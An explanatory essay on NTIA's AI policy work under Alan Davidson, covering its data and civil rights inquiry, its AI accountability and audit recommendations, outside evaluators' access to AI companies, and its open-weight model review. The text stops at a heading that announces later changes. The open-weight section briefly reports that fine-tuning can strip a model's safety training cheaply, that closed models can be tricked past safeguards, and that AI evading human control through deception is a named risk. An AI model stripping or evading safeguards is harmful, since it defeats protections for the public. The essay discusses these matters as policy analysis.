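# NTIA's AI policy work under Alan Davidson, 2022–2025

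## NTIA, Alan Davidson and the 2023 inquiry into data and civil rights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Alan Davidson led it from January 2022 to January 2025, as large language models made artificial intelligence a leading issue in technology policy. Under Davidson, NTIA asked how companies' use of personal data affects civil rights, recommended independent audits of high-risk AI systems, and advised against immediate restrictions on AI models that anyone can download.

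### What NTIA can do

NTIA does not regulate AI companies. It can study a question, bring people together to discuss it, and publish a request for comment, a notice inviting the public to answer questions in writing. The answers go on a docket, the agency's public file. NTIA can then report its conclusions, and Congress, the White House or a regulator decides whether to act on them.

NTIA could advise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, but had no vote on its rules. In November 2022, while the FTC was considering rules on commercial surveillance and data security, NTIA filed a comment urging it to adopt comprehensive privacy rules and to tackle discriminatory decisions by algorithms, according to NTIA's *Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights Request for Comment* (2023). Davidson (2023), in *Time for Action at the Intersection of Privacy and Civil Rights*, described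 the agency's job as thinking about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it says now. That kind of influence depends on access to policymakers. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s Internet Chief Looks to Grow Influence on Online Privacy* quotes Davidson as saying that President Biden and members of Congress "regularly" sought the agency's practical advice on protecting consumers' privacy.

AI policy was a sideline for NTIA, whose main task was paying for networks. Its direct power lay in money and radio spectrum. Its largest programme, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment, had $42.45 billion for high-speed internet networks, and by January 2025 NTIA had committed all the available funding to the 56 states and territories. NTIA's *Technology in Service of Human Progress* (2025), a list of the agency's accomplishments, also covers a $3 billion programme for tribal lands, $2.75 billion for digital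 skills and devices, and a national strategy that identified more than 2,700 megahertz of spectrum to study for new uses. It gives AI one short entry. The agency was also growing fast to handle the grants. Davidson (2025) recalled in a farewell post of the same title that nearly a third of its staff were new to their jobs by the end of his first 18 months.

### Davidson's background and approach

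Davidson started out in 1995 at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. The U.S. Department of Commerce's official biography lists the later jobs. Davidson opened Google's Washington policy office and ran the company's government relations in North and South America until 2012, directed the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, and became the Commerce Department's first Director of Digital Economy under President Obama. Davidson's last job before NTIA was head of global policy at Mozilla, the nonprofit that promotes an open internet. Davidson had therefore spent decades around debates over privacy law and openness, both of which would matter at NTIA, and had seen them as an advocate and from inside a large company.

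Davidson's stated approach to AI was to pursue its benefits and manage its risks together. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*, Davidson (2023) argued that well-made guardrails can help innovation because they show developers what good practice looks like and give them safe room to experiment. Taken alone, this position is compatible with almost any policy.

At a Knight Foundation conference in January 2024, Davidson compared AI audits to financial audits and spoke of building a market of outside auditors, according to Nextgov's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems* (2024). Davidson told the same audience that a risk-averse policymaker might want to be very careful with open models, but that a world in which only a few players have the most powerful systems would carry its own dangers. Davidson did not apply the old case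 for open-source software directly to AI, warning in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) that what people call "open source" AI is very different from open-source software and asking for more precise language. In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Alan Davidson* (2024), Davidson said new laws would almost certainly be necessary in the long run.

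The more precise term is "open-weight model", which means a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs for a given input. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, assigned tasks to agencies across the government, and section 4.6 told NTIA to review models with widely available weights. Davidson's first employer, by then called the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), was among those that filed comments in that review.

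### The privacy, equity and civil rights docket

NTIA's work on data and civil rights began shortly before Davidson took office. In *NTIA Virtual Listening Sessions to Explore Data Privacy, Equity and Civil Rights* (2021), Remaley, then the agency's acting head, invited the public to three online sessions and said a report would follow. Axios, in *Biden administration makes first move on data privacy* (2021), called the plan the administration's first big effort on privacy policy.

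On the afternoon of 14 December 2021, speakers reviewed the privacy and civil rights laws that might apply to harmful data practices. The next afternoon they discussed the harms, including those to groups that civil rights statutes do not cover, and on the afternoon of 16 December they discussed remedies. The speakers NTIA (2022) listed included Bertram Lee of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, and Leigh Freund, president of the Network Advertising Initiative, which represents advertising-technology companies. Both organisations later filed written comments. Participants proposed tighter limits on risky data collection, heavier penalties and outside audits of certain algorithms. They also argued that any new rule should allow for data that helps people detect bias, a complication NTIA was still discussing in 2024.

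Thirteen months later, on 18 January 2023, Davidson announced the request for comment in a speech at Georgetown University's law school. It appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under docket number 230103-0001, and the public had until 6 March to reply. In the speech, Davidson said many people who worked on internet policy in the 1990s would have been surprised that the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and he urged Congress to pass one.

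Job advertisements, one of the notice's main examples, can be discriminatory in two ways. An advertiser may choose an audience by age, sex or race, so that other people never see the vacancy. Even if the advertiser doesn't, the platform's software may still show the advertisement mostly to men or mostly to women. NTIA cited a 2021 audit in which Basileal Imana and colleagues found that job advertisements on Facebook could reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. The audit is good evidence that the skew exists, but much weaker evidence of how many people miss out on work as a result. NTIA asked commenters for specific examples of harm.

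The other leading example was the sale of location data. A record of movements from a Muslim prayer app or an LGBTQ+ dating app can reveal a user's religion or sexual orientation even if the app never asks about it. Advancing Justice | AAJC (2023), an Asian American civil rights group, wrote in its comment that Muslim Pro, a prayer-time app with more than 96 million downloads, had sold its users' detailed location data. The group also wrote that X-Mode, a data broker that worked with such apps, sold location information to US military contractors.

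NTIA arranged its six numbered questions, most with several parts, under four headings:

- **Framing:** how regulators and legislators should approach the civil rights side of commercial data, and whether "privacy" is even the right word for it.
- **Impact:** which practices hurt marginalised groups more often or more severely, and which settings, such as credit, housing, health care and employment, need the closest scrutiny.
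- **Existing law:** which harms privacy and civil rights laws miss, and whether agencies enforce those laws effectively.
- **Solutions:** what principles should guide the administration, and what part audits, product design and industry codes of conduct should play.

US civil rights law distinguishes disparate treatment, which combines a discriminatory outcome with discriminatory intent, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral produces a discriminatory outcome. Some statutes cover only intentional discrimination. NTIA asked how legislators and regulators should address the mismatch between those statutes and automated systems, which can sort people by race or sex without any programmer intending it. It also asked how privacy harms relate to arbitrary or discriminatory decisions, and what means exist to find and correct the wrongs that digital profiles and risk scores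 produce. Testing a system for racial bias may require a company to hold data about race, so the notice also asked when companies should collect such data and with what safeguards.

### What the two sides wanted

In *NTIA Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and eleven other organisations called for a federal privacy law, as did the Network Advertising Initiative (2023) in its comment. The Leadership Conference and the Initiative also both wanted companies to assess their data practices for discriminatory effects and regulators to make fuller use of statutes such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

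The Network Advertising Initiative and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights disagreed about how far existing civil rights statutes reach. The Initiative wrote that enforcers already have several legal tools against discriminatory uses of data. It suggested that NTIA review civil rights laws for gaps and recommend amendments "if necessary". The Leadership Conference already had a list of gaps, drawn from a filing that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had made to the FTC. According to that filing, federal civil rights statutes would allow an online business to charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. A service that uses a biased algorithm to choose which workers to recruit may escape the main employment statute if it does not meet the legal definition of an "employment agency". Several older statutes apply only to intentional discrimination,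 which leaves out much of what an algorithm does. The Initiative acknowledged ambiguities in how old laws apply to modern data processing, but better enforcement would not help where the statutes do not cover the conduct.

Commenters disagreed over whether a federal privacy law should limit the collection of data or only its harmful uses. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted companies to collect, use and share only the data they need to provide the service a consumer expects, known as data minimisation. It also wanted a ban on discriminatory uses, mandatory tests for bias, and explanations of algorithmic decisions. The advertisers wanted one national standard to replace a growing patchwork of state laws, and wanted it to target bad outcomes without broad bans on collection. They argued that data about race can help the people it describes, and pointed to health organisations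 that had used tailored advertising to reach at-risk groups about COVID vaccines. They also noted that their own code already barred members from using advertising data to decide who is eligible for credit, insurance or housing.

The comment from Advancing Justice | AAJC describes an episode that supports both sides of this dispute. In August 2020 Facebook retired the "multicultural affinity" categories that let advertisers reach particular ethnic groups, but advertisers still had tools that find new people who resemble an existing list. When researchers gave one of these tools a list of voters with common Asian surnames in areas with many Asian American residents, it produced a sample made up entirely of Asian people. Targeting by race was still possible without the sensitive label, which supports the advertisers' view that the law should focus on what companies do with data rather than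 on which categories count as sensitive. But Facebook's voluntary change had also failed to prevent such targeting, and the group concluded that only comprehensive federal protections would stop such workarounds. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in a settlement with the Justice Department to stop using one of the tools.

Commenters' remaining disagreement was over who should check companies' conduct. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted independent audits and continuous testing, and dismissed industry codes as voluntary and unenforceable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2023) likewise urged NTIA to back strong oversight rather than what it called an outdated self-regulatory model. The Network Advertising Initiative offered its own yearly reviews of member companies as a model, arguing that a business speaks more candidly to an auditor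 than to a law-enforcement investigator. That argument may have some merit, but the group concedes in the same comment that self-regulation has "obvious limits" without a uniform law, because careful companies must compete with others that keep lower standards. Given those limits, codes of conduct can hardly replace a law, though they can supplement one.

### The missing report

When it launched the inquiry, NTIA (2023) said it was preparing a report on whether and how commercial data practices harm marginalised communities. The report would show how to make better use of current resources and would guide new privacy proposals. Five weeks after the comment period closed, NTIA opened its separate inquiry into AI accountability.

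Sixteen months after the notice, NTIA was still preparing its data report, which it said would include "findings and recommendations". NTIA's *Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights Discussion Roundtables* (2024) describes two further meetings, one on 16 May 2024 with about 15 people from civil society and one on 17 May with about 20 from the private sector. Participants discussed the American Privacy Rights Act, a new privacy bill in Congress, and returned to a problem from the 2021 sessions. Companies need personal data to audit their algorithms for bias, so strict data minimisation could hinder the audits.

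NTIA appears to have published no report from the inquiry. In his farewell post of January 2025, Davidson named two major AI initiatives that NTIA had finished, the 2024 reports on accountability and open weights, but did not mention the data and civil rights inquiry. NTIA's longer list from the same day includes reports on children's online safety and mobile app competition, but nothing from this docket. On its web page for the *Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA still says that the comments "will inform a report". A draft could have stayed inside the Commerce Department, but Congress and the regulators had no published recommendations from NTIA to act on, only the comments and NTIA's notes of its meetings.

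## The AI accountability inquiry, April 2023 to March 2024

On 13 April 2023, in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked the public how to hold companies answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or use. The agency calls this AI accountability. It wanted measures that would give people outside a company reliable evidence that its systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. It also asked how supposed accountability measures might hide risks. The 34 questions covered the tests companies should run before and after release, what makes a certificate credible, which other industries offer useful models, and whether the government should require audits or licences. Comments were due by 12 June.

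NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). Ellen Goodman was the principal author of the report, which gave NTIA's conclusions. About 1,250 comments came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. About 48% of the organisations were companies and trade associations, 37% were advocacy groups, and 15% were academic and other research bodies.

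Nearly half of the individuals who commented objected that AI companies were training models on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. NTIA left that dispute to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, so it barely addressed the most common complaint on its docket in its conclusions. More than 90% of the organisations raised privacy and data protection, and NTIA repeated the administration's call for a comprehensive federal privacy law.

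### From disclosure to consequences

NTIA described accountability as a chain. Companies document and disclose how an AI system works and give outsiders access to it. Evaluators use both to test the system. Courts, regulators and customers then act on the results. NTIA called everything before that last step "accountability inputs", because a disclosure or an audit does not by itself hold anyone accountable. Someone must also be able to respond to a bad result by suing, imposing a penalty or taking their business elsewhere.

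By 2023, developers had begun to publish model cards, short documents about a model's intended uses, performance and training data, but each developer decided what to include. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-sharing site GitHub. For the next version, Llama 2, Meta said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to reveal the size of GPT-4 or how it had trained the model. Goodman wrote that such differences make it hard to compare models and to tell whether a gap in a card reflects the model or an executive's decision. NTIA wanted a standard minimum disclosure, possibly as a label like the one on packaged food.

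Some tests require more than documents. Testing whether a system discriminates may require only its inputs and outputs, but studying what a criminal could do with a stolen model requires far more access. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became the nonprofit METR, told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the access a thief would have. It cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

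NTIA agreed that evaluators need better access, but saw a risk that outsiders could expose trade secrets, weaken the controls that prevent misuse, or reveal personal data. Companies could also sue researchers for breaching copyright or terms of service. Several commenters proposed a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith, and NTIA thought the idea deserved thorough study. It also recommended research into tools that would let evaluators examine a system without exposing its sensitive parts.

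NTIA reserved the word "audit" for evaluations by outsiders. An auditor can check what a company claims about its system, or measure the system against criteria the company did not choose. Checking claims is easier, because the answer is more often a plain yes or no and consumer-protection law already punishes false advertising. But an auditor who only checks claims has little to examine when a company makes few of them, so NTIA wanted every audit to apply some substantive criteria regardless of what the company had claimed.

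### An audit of a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants and advertises it as accurate and free of racial bias. An employer considering it would need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, an example NTIA used. The vendor would need to hear from employers how they use the rankings, since a tool that is harmless as one factor among many could do damage as an automatic cut-off. Once the vendor has documented the tool and given an outside auditor access to it, the auditor could work through the five parts of NTIA's checklist.

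| Part of the checklist | What the auditor would examine in the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Claims | Whether the tool suits this employer's jobs and is as accurate and unbiased as the vendor says |
| Acceptable risk | Whether the tool turns away qualified applicants from some groups more often than others, and whether the vendor has reduced the difference enough |
| Data quality | Where the training data came from, and whether data about existing staff fits the people now applying |
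| Process controls | Whether the vendor consulted workers, monitors the tool in use, fixes new problems, and lets someone outside the development team review it |
| Communication | Whether applicants know the employer uses AI and can question a result, and whether the vendor reports failures to an incident database |

If the auditor finds that the tool wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, a rejected applicant gains evidence for a discrimination claim. Such evidence is otherwise hard to get, because applicants may not know that software was used in the decision. The FTC could pursue the vendor for false advertising, and employers could buy a rival product. Parts of this process already existed in New York City, where a local law requires bias audits of certain hiring tools and requires employers to tell applicants about the tools.

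Commenters disagreed about whether an AI system's developer or the company using it should be accountable for harm. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the companies that use algorithms, because they make the decisions that matter most to society. Others pointed out that developers know things about a system that their customers cannot discover. NTIA held that both should be accountable, according to their roles, and left the division of legal liability to courts, agencies and legislatures.

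The checklist's questions depend on imprecise words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", and NTIA did not say how large a difference between racial groups is too large. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned in its comment that an audit standard may have to set that figure, which is a judgement about values. NTIA answered that the law and norms of each field should decide what counts as discrimination, and that auditors without agreed standards must publish their criteria and methods. Two auditors could still reach opposite verdicts using the same checklist, but readers would be able to see why.

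### The model of financial auditing

NTIA's main model for AI accountability was financial auditing. Davidson (2024) drew the comparison when he presented the agency's conclusions in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, a speech at Yale Law School on 27 March 2024. "We can tell if a company actually has the money it claims," Davidson said, because accounting practices are widely accepted and a system accredits auditors and holds them responsible.

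Several bodies share the work in finance. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, recognises those rules as authoritative. A company's managers prepare and vouch for its accounts, and an independent accounting firm audits them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another nonprofit, sets standards for the audits and registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that carry them out. The SEC oversees this board and approves its rules and budget.

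Commenters suggested AI equivalents for most of these parts. A new board could train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest, and a federal regulator could oversee the use of AI standards across industries. Public companies that develop or use AI could be required to assess their own risk controls every year and have an auditor attest to the result. NTIA presented these ideas for possible adoption.

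The history of financial auditing is also a warning that auditors themselves need supervision. The first audit requirements followed the stock market crash of 1929, but Congress created the oversight board only in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron had raised doubts about the auditors. AI auditors also had no equivalent of the accounting rules to apply. In that respect they were more like the people who assess companies' environmental and social records, whose criteria vary so much that a certificate may mean little. Goodman drew some encouragement from that field, which became more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or rewarded better reporting.

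### Licences, costs and timing

OpenAI told NTIA that it supported "registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Microsoft also favoured licences, with advance notice of large training runs and extensive testing before release. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, argued that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Large companies may favour licences because they can handle the paperwork more easily than smaller rivals, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that doesn't sell models, also wanted powerful systems to be certified before release.

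NTIA neither endorsed nor rejected OpenAI's proposal. It thought certifying every AI system was impractical, and said the benefits of requiring proof before release must be weighed against keeping the market open to newcomers. It recommended further thought about certifying some high-risk systems before release, and listed this among the jobs a central government body might do.

The technology arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit could run to "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, which favoured mandatory checks, called the costs modest compared with those of developing a system. They could both be right, because a bill that is minor for a developer spending many millions on training a model might put a startup selling hiring software out of business. NTIA replied that it would save money to share standards, let auditors ask specific questions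 instead of obtaining all the underlying data, and build on the assessments companies already make for themselves. It also wanted to tie requirements to risk, which helps small companies with harmless products but not those with high-risk ones.

The most difficult dispute was over when to require audits. TechNet, a trade group, said it was too early to mandate outside audits. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers' personnel departments, said there were no mature standards yet for judging bias in AI systems. GovAI, a research centre, wrote that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. International standards bodies usually take about three years to produce a standard, so the shortage of standards was unlikely to end soon.

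NTIA conceded much of this, accepting that the government might not yet be able to require audits of all high-risk systems and that any requirements might need a delayed start. But it argued that requiring audits would speed the field's growth. This is plausible, since few students will train as AI auditors unless they expect to find work, and few companies will pay for an audit that neither the law nor their customers require.

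The danger is that companies could satisfy a new rule with weak audits in its early years. Goodman had helped coin the term "audit-washing" for this in a 2023 article with Julia Trehu. NTIA acknowledged that relaxing the rules on independence would produce more auditors but possibly worse audits. A delay would help only if somebody used the time to write standards and train people. NTIA set no date or test for when the requirements should begin.

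### The eight recommendations

NTIA sorted its eight recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. For guidance, it recommended that federal agencies work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, standard disclosures, and how liability law applies to AI. For support, it recommended investing in people and tools, such as federal evaluators, test datasets and computing power, and in research on evaluation methods and ways to trace AI-generated content. Much of this depended on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which was working on AI testing under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

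The regulatory recommendations went further. Agencies would require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed", under existing or new powers. The government would become better able to handle risks that cut across industries, and might keep national registers of high-risk systems, AI incidents and audits. Federal contractors and grant recipients would have to follow sound practices for any AI they used in the work. This last measure would let the government influence the market through its purchasing, without waiting for rules that applied to all sellers.

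NTIA wrote that federal policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that some measures should be compulsory, in proportion to risk. It was more cautious about which ones, saying that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances". At Yale, Davidson said more directly that the government "ought to require independent audits" of the riskiest systems, such as any that could endanger people's health or physical safety. A regulator or Congress would have had to act to put either proposal into effect.

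### The case for voluntary frameworks

Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, objected to NTIA's conclusions on the day the agency published them. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, and that audit rules would divert money to auditors and lawyers instead. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt more easily to a fast-changing technology.

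The point about adaptability has some merit, since a legal requirement built on a standard that took three years to write could be out of date when it took effect. But a voluntary approach also lets companies disclose less over time. Companies had already tried voluntary disclosure in the model cards, and Meta had disclosed less about the training data of its second model than of its first.

Omaar's point about staffing is harder to judge because the statement did not estimate how many engineers the audits would displace. NTIA also gave no figures for its opposing claim that audits would increase adoption of AI by raising confidence in it. Omaar's objection is strongest against a rule covering all AI systems, but NTIA proposed mandatory audits only for high-risk ones.

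### Independent evaluation since 2024

In late 2026 two leading AI companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It likened them to resident bank examiners, a model ARC had recommended to NTIA in 2023. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

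These arrangements offer the kind of close access that NTIA's commenters had asked for but only partly meet NTIA's other criteria. NTIA had warned that nondisclosure agreements can stop testers from telling the public what they find. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

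Even a limited right to redact can keep much of the evidence from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check METR's conclusion against the redacted evidence, and NTIA had wanted auditors to show their work so that others could evaluate it.

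The evaluators' independence is also limited, because each company chose which evaluators to give access. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A bank does not choose its examiners, who report to an institution with legal power over it. METR has no such power, so when it finds a problem, the company decides what to do unless a regulator, a court or customers respond.

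The agreements also cover only a small part of what NTIA had in mind. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can study how a model behaves and how the company manages it, but will not usually see how an employer uses the model to rank job applicants. Someone would have to audit the hiring tool to learn that.

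## The review of open-weight models, October 2023 to July 2024

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company that released them cannot recall those copies or fix faults that an auditor later finds. In section 4.6 of his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather views on open-weight models from companies, academics and civil society. NTIA then had to report to the president on the models' benefits and risks and recommend policy. The order's deadline was 270 days, according to Public Knowledge, a technology-policy advocacy group.

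NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to reply. It asked nine questions, most with several parts. The first was about how to define "widely available", and whether a model counts once 10,000 people or organisations have it, or once a million do. NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release, whether websites that host models should reject unsafe ones, and whether the amount of computing used in training would remain a useful measure of risk.

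NTIA received 332 comments, less than a quarter of the number in the accountability inquiry, and held two public events. It published its conclusions on 30 July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate.

### What changes when weights are public

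Anyone who has a model's weights can modify it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, costs far less than building one from scratch. A university can use it to adapt a model to a language that the developer neglected, but fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who had stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without harming its performance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in its comment that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final". It gave the example of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

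The developer also can't see how people use the model. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and analyse patient records without sending them to another company, but a criminal can use the model just as privately. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated hackers who were using its closed models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA also concluded from the episode that hostile governments may use closed models even when open ones are available.

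Finally, a developer cannot recall a model once it is released, because people who have downloaded it can pass it on even if the hosting website deletes it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards too, but the developers of those models can monitor requests and respond.

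### Which models counted

Among open-weight models, Biden's order covered only "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, suit a wide range of uses and have at least tens of billions of parameters, which include its weights. It also had to be very good at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if it had safeguards against such uses.

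The size requirement was already out of date when NTIA reported. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released after Biden signed the order, has 8 billion parameters, too few to qualify. NTIA noted that on several benchmarks it still beat Llama 2 70B, which is large enough to qualify. Evo, with about 7 billion parameters, is also too small to qualify.

NTIA suggested that policymakers also consider a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users. It did not propose a new threshold, and explained in an endnote why progress might justify either a lower or a higher one. If small models become more dangerous, a rule should cover more of them. But if training becomes so cheap that many people can do it, a broad rule may be impossible to enforce.

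### The test for marginal risk

NTIA did not ask simply whether open-weight models can cause harm. It asked about their marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. Many commenters wanted this approach, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Public Knowledge. The aim was to avoid restricting open models more tightly than equally risky alternatives. NTIA set three conditions, which it also applied to benefits:

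1. The risk must differ in size between models with open weights and comparable closed models.
2. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It must come from future releases, over and above the risk from open models already in circulation.

Fake sexual images show how much these conditions exclude. People were already using open models to make such images of children, and of adults who had not consented. This was easier than using closed models, whose owners can block requests, or older photo-editing software, which took skill and time. Closed models could still produce fake sexual images, and those of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from one. But the open models used were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which can generate sexual images of children, has 860 million parameters,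 less than a tenth of NTIA's minimum of 10 billion. According to NTIA, no open text-to-image model then exceeded that minimum. People also already had copies of the small models on their computers, so a larger model would meet the third condition only if it made the problem worse.

NTIA nevertheless called these images an increase in marginal risk. It had compared open models with closed ones and with older technology, but had not made the comparison with small AI models that its own conditions required. Applying those conditions strictly is more useful for policy, because restricting large models would not have affected the image generators. NTIA listed that as a drawback of restrictions. Still, one of the best-documented harms from open weights fell outside the review that Biden had ordered, and NTIA could do little more than describe it.

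The condition about future releases is hard to meet because researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results may not apply to the next one. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release, when a restriction would do the least good. The agency's partial answer was to monitor closed models, because open models tend to match their abilities later.

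Comparing each release with the one before can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If five successive models each make an attack slightly easier, each adds little risk over its predecessor, yet the fifth may be far more dangerous than the first. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but none of its three conditions would detect such a gradual increase.

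### What NTIA found

NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It added that an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as instructions. The worry was about later models, especially any that learned from specialised biological data or became better at multi-step reasoning. NTIA's finding rested on a few small studies, and the Johns Hopkins centre noted that these had not covered models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature, or language models used with biological design tools.

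The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, and NTIA thought the most significant near-term danger might be more convincing phishing messages. Yet attackers could already get capable hacking tools for free. Defenders also gain from open models, because they can search their own systems for weaknesses without sharing sensitive data with an outside company. Which side gains more depends partly on whether defenders install fixes before attackers find the same flaws, and NTIA did not try to estimate how often that happens.

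NTIA saw both risks and benefits in foreign use of American open-weight models. A rival government could build military tools on them and save the money and computing power needed to train its own, which would undercut US controls on exports of advanced chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. But developers abroad who build on American models have less reason to choose a rival's, and NTIA thought wide use of US models would help the United States set international norms for AI and strengthen its ties with allies. NTIA did not know how much American open models were contributing to foreign military research.

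Open weights seemed likely to help competition among companies that build products on AI models. A startup can adapt a model without paying to develop one, and without fear that a larger rival will cut off its access. NTIA expected much less effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, because a company with a model's weights would still need chips, data and staff to train the next one. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while a proposed national research resource for AI had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also warned that many open models could make the market look more competitive than it was, and that a company might give a model away to draw developers into its own technology.

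The benefits for safety research were more concrete. Outsiders with access to weights can study how a model works internally, look for biases and test its safeguards, which they can do only to a limited extent through a company's website. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, said Google researchers had found such models useful too. In an early version of a paper on language models' harmful tendency to memorise training data, the researchers wrote that the work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's models and data. But access to weights also lets people remove safeguards, and NTIA accepted that careless developers might ignore safety practices altogether.

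NTIA did not decide whether the risks outweighed the benefits, overall or on any of these subjects. It wrote that models were changing too quickly for anyone to tell.

### The dispute over restrictions

Commenters who favoured tighter control mostly wanted developers to release models in stages. Anthony Barrett argued that a developer should first offer access through a controlled service and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged after sufficient time. The Transformative Futures Institute also preferred controlled access, which lets a developer block misuse and keep testing. The Johns Hopkins centre considered the biological risks grave enough for the government to have export controls ready, though it did not ask for them immediately.

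Databricks, a company that develops open models, told NTIA that the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights, and wanted them to remain legal "even at the frontier level". GitHub, which hosts open-source code, saw no evidence to support government restrictions. The Abundance Institute argued that the First Amendment protects people who publish weights, because weights communicate information to a computer. Courts have accepted a similar argument for some software, but NTIA also cited the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies any general right to distribute weights. Companies on both sides had a financial interest, since OpenAI sold access to closed models and Databricks wanted customers for open ones.

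The disagreement was largely about what to do while the evidence was poor. Because release is permanent, a mistaken release does more harm than a mistaken delay, which favours caution. NTIA gave more weight to how a ban would limit knowledge, since researchers and regulators learn about models partly by using open ones. It also feared that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules. Both arguments are weaker against a short delay for one dangerous model than against a general ban, and NTIA accepted that narrow restrictions might do less harm. It advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

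Advocates of openness welcomed this. In New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, which Davidson had once directed, approved of the focus on marginal risk and the call for better evidence. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and said NTIA had correctly found that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restriction. Garcia's account is correct but incomplete. NTIA found that nobody had yet measured the risks of open models well enough, which does not show that the models were safe.

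### Three premises since July 2024

NTIA's advice was explicitly about the evidence of mid-2024, and three of the facts behind it have since changed or become doubtful.

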